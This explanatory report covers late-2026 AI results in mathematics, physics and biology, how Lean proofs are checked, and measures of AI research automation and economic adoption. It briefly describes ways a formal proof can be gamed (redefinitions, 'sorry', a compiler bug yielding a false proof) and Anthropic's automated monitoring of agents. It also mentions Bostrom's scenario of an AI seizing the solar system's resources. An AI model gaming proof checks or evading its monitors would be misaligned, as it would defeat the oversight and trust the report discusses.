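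Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who had doubted in 2020 that a computer could find Euclid's idea, noted on 12 November that nobody had yet run the standard tests on many of them.

Other mathematicians have nevertheless begun to use and rework the results, so the proofs have added to human understanding as well as to the list of known theorems. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several outside projects. Joris Roos, for example, wrote a Lean proof of one estimate from a plan based on OpenAI's argument, and Alex Kontorovich developed a direct Lean proof of another result, a weakened form of the Riemann Hypothesis. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026) gives a shorter, more readable proof of the same result, but with a weaker bound.

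### What the Riemann Hypothesis states

The Riemann zeta function is an infinite sum:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

This works when $s$ is a complex number whose real part is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All its other zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that this real part is always ½.

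The zeros are important because they limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. A function called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to a given number $x$. When $x$ is one billion, the estimate is only about 1,700 too high, out of nearly 51 million primes. If the Riemann Hypothesis is true, the error cannot grow much faster than $\sqrt{x}$.

OpenAI's October result, the quasi-Riemann Hypothesis, ruled out zeros with a real part above 11/12, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to $x$ to roughly $x^{11/12}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error for primes up to $10^{120}$ is at most about $10^{110}$ under this result and $10^{60}$ under the full Riemann Hypothesis.

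### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a result related to the Riemann Hypothesis but could not resolve the hypothesis. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the problem was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis and of a generalisation of it.

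Alpöge provided the initial strategy and worked intensively with Claude for about six weeks, according to Port. In the later stages, Claude proposed several surprising steps that proved critical. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote in a note quoted by Mint (2026). He also said he was publishing before he had mastered a large area of the mathematics around the proof.

The result is therefore evidence of what a strong number theorist and a model can do together, but not of how far the model would have got alone or with a less expert partner. The account of who did what also comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before, and he acknowledged that people might be suspicious of the timing. Anyone with enough computing power can check the proof, but outsiders cannot check the division of labour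 in the same way.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper, because written versions were more than 250,000 pages long. A day later, the groups that develop Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, certified the proof. Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had set out four questions for any AI-generated Lean proof, and the groups answered each one in their certification.

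Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches what its user meant to prove. A valid proof of the wrong statement does not solve the intended problem. One result in OpenAI's release could easily be mistaken for a different theorem. The Calderón problem is whether electrical measurements on the surface of an object determine the conductivity inside. OpenAI's Lean proof in this area shows that they do not always do so for one very irregular class of materials, which is a different result from the theorem that they do for certain smooth materials.

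Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adapted the statement to suit the proof. The statement is that if $\zeta(s) = 0$ and $s$ is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of $s$ is ½.

Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's Lean library without errors and obtained the same exported proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Compiling is necessary but proves little on its own, because Lean lets an author write the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains.

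Redefining "zeta function" or "zero" anywhere in the 17 million lines of Alpöge's library could make its final theorem trivial. To rule this out, the checkers put the official statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib's definitions. A comparison by two independent tools showed that this statement was identical to the theorem the library had proved.

**Could the checker be faulty?** Lean verifies each logical step with a small program called the kernel. Hindustan Times notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The official kernel and several of these independent checkers accepted Alpöge's proof. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs, assuming standard set theory, that they never accept a false proof. The checks used an exported copy containing only the proof steps, in case the original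 files held malicious code.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug of this kind, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. For a one-byte piece of text cut from an impossibly distant position, Lean's definition gave an empty text, while its compiled code gave the whole text. Together, the results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

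The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The trick also needed an option to trust Lean's compiler. Lean reports the use of that option as an extra axiom when a user asks what a proof assumes. Alpöge's proof uses only the standard axioms, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

The evidence for the theorem is therefore very strong, probably stronger than for most long proofs that human referees have approved. An error would have to be in a short statement that experts have examined, or in several independently written programs at once.

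### Whether anyone understands the proof

Checking a proof in Lean does not show why the theorem is true. Mathematicians want an explanation because they value problems like the Riemann Hypothesis mainly for the new ideas that a solution requires. Tao said in March 2026 that a proof of the hypothesis would surely need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's proof may contain both. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted in the Quanta article that Torres summarises, said the proof drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

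Five days after the release, a version of about 76,000 lines appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. VentureBeat credits it to Luke Sernau and collaborators, while other accounts credit a team at Anthropic. Independent checkers have accepted it too, and readable guides have begun to appear. At 40 lines to a page, it would still fill 1,900 pages. Brian Conrey, an expert on the hypothesis, told AFP that there would be simpler ways to prove it.

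A rival proof shows that readability and reliability are separate. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil's colleague Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil noted that readers had used AI models to find problems in the argument. People could not yet rely on Masullo's argument as they could on Alpöge's, although Masullo's was the one they could follow.

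Tao (2026) had warned of a worse outcome in early September, before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* describes a hypothetical company that uses huge amounts of computation to search for a solution and keeps the process secret. The company would technically have solved the problem while adding almost nothing to mathematics. Alpöge's proof is public, so others can extract ideas from it, though they have only begun to.

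The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the $1 million prize. Its rules require a solution to be published in a refereed journal and then withstand two years of scrutiny. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the rules dated from before AI and that discussions were continuing (UA.News, *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*). The institute still lists the problem as open, which reflects its procedure and doesn't imply that it doubts the proof.

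### VP and VNP

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. Leslie Valiant conjectured this in 1979 as an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P and NP are different.

Two formulas for a square table of numbers illustrate how VP and VNP may differ. For the table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For a table with 20 rows, each formula adds up about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand multiplications. Nobody has found a similar one for the permanent, and the best known methods take roughly twice as many steps for each added row. VP contains the determinant and other formulas that can be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications. VNP contains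 everything in VP and also the permanent. If the classes differ, some formulas in VNP have no such shortcut.

These proofs are less secure than the Riemann proof because of Buzzard's first question, whether the Lean statements match the mathematical claims. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's paper, which Claude wrote, as disclosing that this "was judged only by AI readers". A statement about whole classes of computation also involves more definitions than the Riemann Hypothesis does, and a mistake in any of them could change what the theorem means. Human experts can check the match by reading the definitions, which is much less work than reading the proofs.

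### Physics and biology

Physicists have sought a quantum theory of gravity for decades. On 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI, posted an 83-page preprint, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, that proposes one for empty space. He had worked on it with Astra, using about 400 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The preprint claims to recover Einstein's equations at low energies and the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole. Checking a theory in physics involves more than confirming that its derivation is correct.

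Other physicists have not verified Astra's work and are contesting it, though journalists asked in headlines whether Astra had found a theory of everything. Such a theory must at least agree with known formulas. Even if Lean confirmed every line, that would show only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Testing whether those assumptions describe nature requires experiments, which are extremely difficult in quantum gravity.

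A more modest result did come with Lean proofs. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist visiting OpenAI, provided a strategy for defining the Standard Model (the theory of the known particles) on a grid of points in space and time. Astra led the detailed proof work. Craig called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". Among other things, physicists still have to show that the theory behaves properly as the grid becomes finer.

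Biology depends even more on experiment. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). Checking such a claim takes a laboratory, materials and time. A failed attempt to reproduce the result may mean that the claim is false or that someone made a laboratory error, and a proof checker cannot determine which.

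The dispute that followed was over how much Claude had contributed. A research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Repeating the experiments would not settle the dispute, because the enzymes would behave the same way whoever had found them. To judge Claude's contribution, outsiders would need a record of what the researchers gave it and what it added. Unpublished laboratory results can contain most of a discovery. Claude could not have been given a complete proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in the same way, because nobody is known to have had one.

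The table compares the main results as they stood in early December 2026.

| Result | Human role | Verification | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up (OpenAI) | a few mathematicians coordinated about 10,000 agents | Lean code for the theorem; the written argument differs from it in places | looks correct to experts; not fully checked |
| October manuscripts (OpenAI) | a single prompt in most cases, by Quanta's count | Lean proofs for many; outside checks of some | varies by result; others are already building on several |
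| Riemann Hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | initial strategy and about six weeks of expert guidance | passed all four Lean checks | certified; not yet fully understood; prize undecided |
| VP and VNP differ (Anthropic and OpenAI) | not described in detail | Lean proofs; only AI readers compared Anthropic's formal statements with its claims | claimed |
| Standard Model on a grid (Craig and Astra) | strategy from Craig | Lean proofs of the mathematics | an answer in principle; major questions open |
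| Quantum gravity (Chandrasekaran and Astra) | a physicist worked with the model throughout | none independent | contested |
| Enzyme system (Anthropic) | disputed | depends on laboratory work | dispute over the origin of the findings |

### A warning sign or a mathematical talent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had once bet on an Olympiad gold medal, reacted to the Riemann proof with alarm. He called the hypothesis the one mathematical result people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the announcement to a private company revealing a huge stock of enriched uranium. In Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy Lee took seriously the possibility that the proof was such a warning, but he also suggested that the models' ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. The same models might struggle to plan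 a wedding or produce a podcast.

Yudkowsky deserves credit for naming a test in advance, because doing so prevents people from deciding afterwards what a result means. But the best-known earlier use of the hypothesis in this context was meant to show how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. His story does not imply that any system able to find a proof must also be able to take over a solar system, and the real proof needed only a company's computers and a mathematician.

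The evidence for a broader ability is still much better than it was after the Olympiad. An Olympiad problem takes hours and needs only school mathematics, while this proof took weeks and combined many branches of mathematics. Few people would have said beforehand that a system could do this without general ability. Bridson, who does not work for an AI company, made a stronger claim than most. He told the BBC that in terms of pure intellectual power, there is practically nothing left that only humans can do, according to SBS's *AI가 수학 난제 '리만 가설' 풀었다면…상금 14억 원은 누가 받을까*.

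Lee's explanation fits more of the other evidence. Lean gives a system instant feedback on every step, as it did for AlphaProof, but nothing gives it that feedback when it plans a wedding. The models in METR's November tests did poorly at designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments, two tasks that also lack an automatic check. Performance was uneven even within mathematics, since Astra left 66 of the 68 Erdős problems unsolved. Lee presented the idea only as a possibility, though, and models may still learn to do well on tasks that are slow to check.

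The two views also differ because Yudkowsky was writing about danger, and a system can be dangerous without being general. Modern encryption, for instance, depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A model that was superhuman only at mathematics and programming could do great harm if it solved one of these problems, but it would not meet any definition of AGI that requires ability across most human tasks.

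## Measures of how far AI research is automated

A single proof of a famous conjecture doesn't show how much of a researcher's ordinary work a machine can do. AI companies have begun to measure that more directly, mainly in their own field, AI research. *Research automation* is the share of research work that AI systems do in place of people, or the speed at which they do it.

### From medals to research

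A month after the gold-medal scores of July 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his colleague Szymon Sidor discussed on the company's podcast how to measure progress towards AGI (*AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, 2025). Sidor recalled that a few years earlier they had considered defining AGI as the ability to solve every problem on the mathematical olympiad. They had reasoned that a model that good at mathematics should be able to disrupt a number of fields that people can model mathematically.

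Pachocki said he now thought first about whether AI could automate the discovery and production of new technology. Natural conversation, solving mathematics problems and doing research had once seemed similar, he explained, but had turned out to be "quite distinct capabilities". Individual benchmarks had also become less informative. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, a higher score on one benchmark usually meant a better model overall. Developers had since learned to train efficiently for particular abilities, so a model could be far better at mathematics than at writing.

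Sidor suggested ChatGPT's popularity as another measure, because its users care about many things that mathematicians and programmers overlook. Pachocki thought this would miss an important case, in which a company invents something that benefits a great many people by using far more computing power than any customer would buy.

### Why AI research in particular

Pachocki's reason for starting with AI research was that a company of AI researchers naturally thinks about automating its own work. The more important reason is that if AI speeds up AI research, better systems arrive sooner and can speed up the research again. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers regard AI's growing role in the leading companies as a sign that full automation is coming. Experts disagree about this.

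Even if AI speeds up research, this does not necessarily produce runaway progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.25 times as fast. If the work never gets harder, the next three generations take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, and the total never exceeds 60 months, however many generations there are. If each generation also requires 1.25 times as much work as the last, every one takes 12 months. If it requires 1.5 times as much, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months, so progress slows even though AI is helping more and more. Measures of research automation cover only the speed-up, not the increase in work each generation requires.

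Automating AI research would not by itself meet most definitions of AGI. AI research is one occupation, with a lot of programming and numerical feedback, whereas Nilsson's employment test also includes jobs such as roofer and receptionist. But a system that could do all of an AI researcher's job would have to choose questions, judge ambiguous results and abandon bad ideas, which few benchmarks test. It might also help build a later system that does meet the definitions.

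### OpenAI's intern and researcher

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher is meant to advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) under human supervision, with each improvement helping to produce the next.

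The main difference is that an intern receives a well-defined task, whereas a researcher has to work out which tasks are worth defining. Neither definition specifies a success rate, so outsiders cannot check OpenAI's announcement against a fixed standard.

OpenAI published data on how its agents perform. An AI classifier estimated how long each request from a researcher would take a person and whether the agent succeeded, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Even if agents had succeeded at half of all such tasks, they would have completed fewer than a quarter without help. These tasks are much shorter than the "few days" in the definition of an intern.

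By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. Until June the agents' total had been below the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Ten hours of agent time add the same amount to the total whether they lead to a discovery or go into a failed approach.

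OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output rose in every category between January and August, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. That fraction is a little hard to interpret because OpenAI measured it in tokens, and a decision to cancel a project takes a dozen tokens while writing a program takes thousands. Still, the small share fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities and choose which results to pursue.

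Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with faulty experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This is one of the more telling signs of automation, because researchers presumably would have kept coming if the agents' answers had been useless.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic measures the division of labour itself. On 17 September 2026, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index, based on another Epoch AI scale. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the upper levels:

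| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, collaborates | large portions of a task | direct it closely |
| AL4, leads | most of a task, from a high-level prompt | supervise |
| AL5, fully autonomous | finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | nothing |

In August, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3, the level for collaboration, or above, so collaboration accounted for at least 64 percent. Anthropic found no area of work at AL5. The word "led" suggests more independence than Claude had, since a person still chose the task and supervised it.

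The supervision is also largely automated. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor screened every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or about 21,000 of a billion decisions that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at around 50 of them. These numbers cover safety monitoring. Researchers also check the work they have asked for, but people could not read everything 30,000 agents do.

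Anthropic calculated the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. A model might overrate the contribution of a system much like itself, or credit it with a decision that people made in an unrecorded conversation. A constant bias would distort the 26 percent figure more than the rise, because it would affect both months. But if researchers began to write more about their use of Claude over those six months, the index could overstate the rise too. Human raters could test for both problems by rating a random sample.

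The threshold between levels can also make a gradual change look sudden. If a quarter of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of it to AL4 by August. The same shift could have happened if researchers began giving one broad instruction where they used to give ten small ones. The index rose enormously, but Claude's research ability may not have risen in the same proportion.

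### What 26 percent could mean for speed

It is tempting to read the index as time saved. A project that used to take 100 working days provides a simple test. If AI takes over 26 of those days and does the work instantly, 74 days remain, and the project goes 100/74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The general rule is Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to calculate the benefit of speeding up one part of a process:

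$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Here $S$ is the overall speed-up, $f$ is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and $k$ is how many times faster that part becomes. If $f$ is 0.26, $S$ cannot exceed 1.35, however large $k$ gets. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate the work that took half of the original time, or triple the speed of the work that took three quarters of it.

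The limit of 1.35 depends on the assumptions that the steps follow one another, that the AI-led share of the work equals its share of the original time, and that everything else takes as long as before. Any of these could be wrong, since a supervised task still takes some human time, and the 64 percent of the work on which Claude collaborates may go faster, or slower if people have to correct a lot of errors. The table shows how much these possibilities matter for the same 100-day project, with 26 days of AI-led work, 64 of collaboration and 10 of other work.

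| Assumption | Days needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI-led work takes half as long; the rest is unchanged | 87 | 1.15 |
| AI-led work takes no time; the rest is unchanged | 74 | 1.35 |
| AI-led work takes no time; collaboration makes work 1.5 times as fast | 53 | 1.9 |

The same index value can therefore occur with either a slight acceleration or a near doubling of research speed. AI may also lead work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as an extra experiment that was not worth an afternoon of a researcher's time. That work raises the index without saving any time.

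Bottlenecks are already visible. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint, which Anthropic described as an example of Amdahl's law. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and names computing power as another limit. Its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI could not attribute the whole increase to the agents because its computing power had also grown.

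### Estimates of the actual pace

Anthropic's estimates of its pace are much lower than the growth of the index might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The next month, in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of its pace. These findings are compatible with the index, since one would expect them if people still do, direct or check most of the work.

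Staff surveys are an obvious but poor way to estimate how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

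Another problem is that more output does not always mean faster progress. A researcher who makes four charts in the time one used to take is no further along if one chart would have answered the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses this distinction to dispute a claimed fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. It proposes tracking "serial labor acceleration", roughly how much faster the staff would have to work without AI to make the same progress. Its low-confidence guess is about 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering. A factor of 1.55 is equivalent to saving about 35 percent of working time, compared with 75 percent for a factor of 4. The estimate is consistent with Anthropic's view that its pace has not doubled.

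Outside evaluators with access to a company's records should be able to do better. METR tried this at Anthropic and was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. Even with access, METR remained uncertain because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

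### Research by agents, judged by outsiders

Experiments outside the companies avoid the secrecy, but they test only a small part of the research process. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun the analysis and confirm the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing a study is useful, but it doesn't test whether a model can choose the research question or the method.

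In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the resulting studies. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

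The original authors had worked on the same questions, so they were well placed to spot a shallow answer, but they may also have favoured their own approach. Two case studies also cannot establish a failure rate. The agents' success at engineering nevertheless matches OpenAI's own records, in which agents wrote a great deal of code and did very little high-level planning. It also fits METR's November tests, in which models designed new evaluations that the staff did not find useful. Both models in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are older than GPT-6 Astra, so later systems may do better.

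### Perplexity as a measure of progress

Research automation is only worth measuring if the research leads to better models, and Pachocki has proposed a way to track that directly. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he argued that developers should publish the *perplexity* of their base models. A base model is a language model after its first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, and before developers shape it into an assistant. Perplexity measures how well it predicts the next token in text that the developers kept out of its training:

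$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the test text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token based on the tokens before it. $L$ is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss. A model that always gives ten tokens, including the correct one, an equal probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. The minimum is 1, but no model can reach it on real text because most sentences can continue in more than one natural way.

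Pachocki argues that one number has tracked a wide range of abilities. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists most of the values he gave. The last column of the table shows the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct token, calculated from these values assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI's models could do | Typical probability of the correct token |
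|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | hold a fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | reason usefully in written steps | 40% |
| below 0.8 | transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics | above 45% |
| about 0.76 | answer long-standing open questions in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | not yet known | about 50% |

Benchmarks that challenged GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, but perplexity can distinguish both models from the newest ones, so Pachocki expects perplexity to remain informative. He also wants developers to agree not to exceed certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they can monitor their models better.

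But Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.7, so a threshold for AGI on this scale would be a guess.

Perplexity also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In those years OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and reached the gold-medal score at the IMO. Anyone who followed only perplexity would have missed most of that progress. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and Mowshowitz describes the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap.

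Log-perplexity is difficult to compare between companies because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. The model that splits it into 250 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while the one that splits it into 200 longer tokens has 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the models would still have to be tested on the same text, which is feasible. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* reports that Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

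If AI is speeding up AI research, perplexity should fall faster than it otherwise would. OpenAI's perplexity curve did steepen sharply in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of basic advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data.

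## Use, productivity and employment in the economy

Researchers control the conditions of most AI tests. Once people use a system for work, its effects can also appear in companies' accounts, payrolls and national statistics. This evidence is most relevant to economic definitions of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter. Two Microsoft executives have proposed tests based on this kind of evidence.

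### Nadella's growth test and Suleyman's million dollars

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed economic growth as his test in Patel's February 2025 interview *Satya Nadella*. "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%," he said. Just before that, he had also mentioned 7 percent, and 5 percent after inflation for developed countries. He dismissed companies' announcements of their own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking." He reasoned that if intelligence became cheap and abundant, the industries that used it would gain more than the technology companies that sold it, so the whole economy would grow faster.

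The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. At 10 percent it would double in just over seven. AI could change a great deal of work without bringing growth close to 10 percent. If it halved the cost of work that makes up a fifth of the economy, the same output would need only 90 percent of the resources. Putting the rest to equally good use would raise output by about 11 percent, which over five years would add roughly two percentage points to annual growth. Fast growth is also possible without AI. China's economy grew by nearly 10 percent a year for three decades while it built factories and moved workers out of farming.

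Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a test for a single system in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). He would give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People could approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. He thought a system that could do this could be as little as two years away.

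Hackaday's *The Turing Test is Dead* (2023) objected that most people would fail this test, while a simple script that picks mutual funds could pass it given enough time. The deadline rules out the script, because money growing at 7 percent a year takes 34 years to increase tenfold. But the version Suleyman gave in January 2026, at least as reported in Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026), had no deadline, though it added that the AI must make the money legally.

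A bigger problem is that selling products takes luck as well as skill, so if many agents tried, one might succeed by chance. As with Olympiad medals, one success would prove little unless the testers also published the failures. Suleyman called a system that passed "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between current AI and AGI.

### How many firms use AI

Neither test is much use for assessing the present, so economists look at smaller effects, starting with how many firms use AI. The US Census Bureau has the best sample. It surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks, drawn from a panel of 1.2 million, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025 it asked only whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about any business function, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable. On the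 new question, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Other counts are far higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product in September 2026. That figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, who are not a random sample of firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries and found that about 70 percent of firms used AI. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) also report high figures from surveys of small businesses.

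| Source | Businesses covered | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Kent Applied | US businesses of all sizes | use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| St. Louis Fed | apparently Ramp's customers | paying for an AI product or service | over 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | active use, according to executives | about 70% |
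| PYMNTS | small and medium-sized businesses | at least occasional use | 74% |
| The Tribune | 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses | any use | 86% |

The Census figure is the most representative of businesses, but it counts a corner shop and a national bank equally. Willison's chart shows that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. The AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion reports in *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, its article on a Census working paper, that 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

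Businesses can also use AI for only minor tasks. Just 15 percent of those in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully built it into their core operations. A bakery that asks a chatbot for a slogan and an insurer that uses AI agents to process claims both count as users, but only the insurer provides much evidence about what AI can do.

### Profits and the reorganisation of work

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 percent. In an earlier survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80 percent of firms reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years.

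The benefits could have grown even though the figure stayed at 37 percent. A company whose profits rose by 1 percent because of AI last year and by 10 percent this year counts the same in both years. Competition can also keep a gain from showing up in profits. If all accounting firms can prepare a tax return in half the time, they may all cut their fees, so their clients benefit but the firms' profits stay the same.

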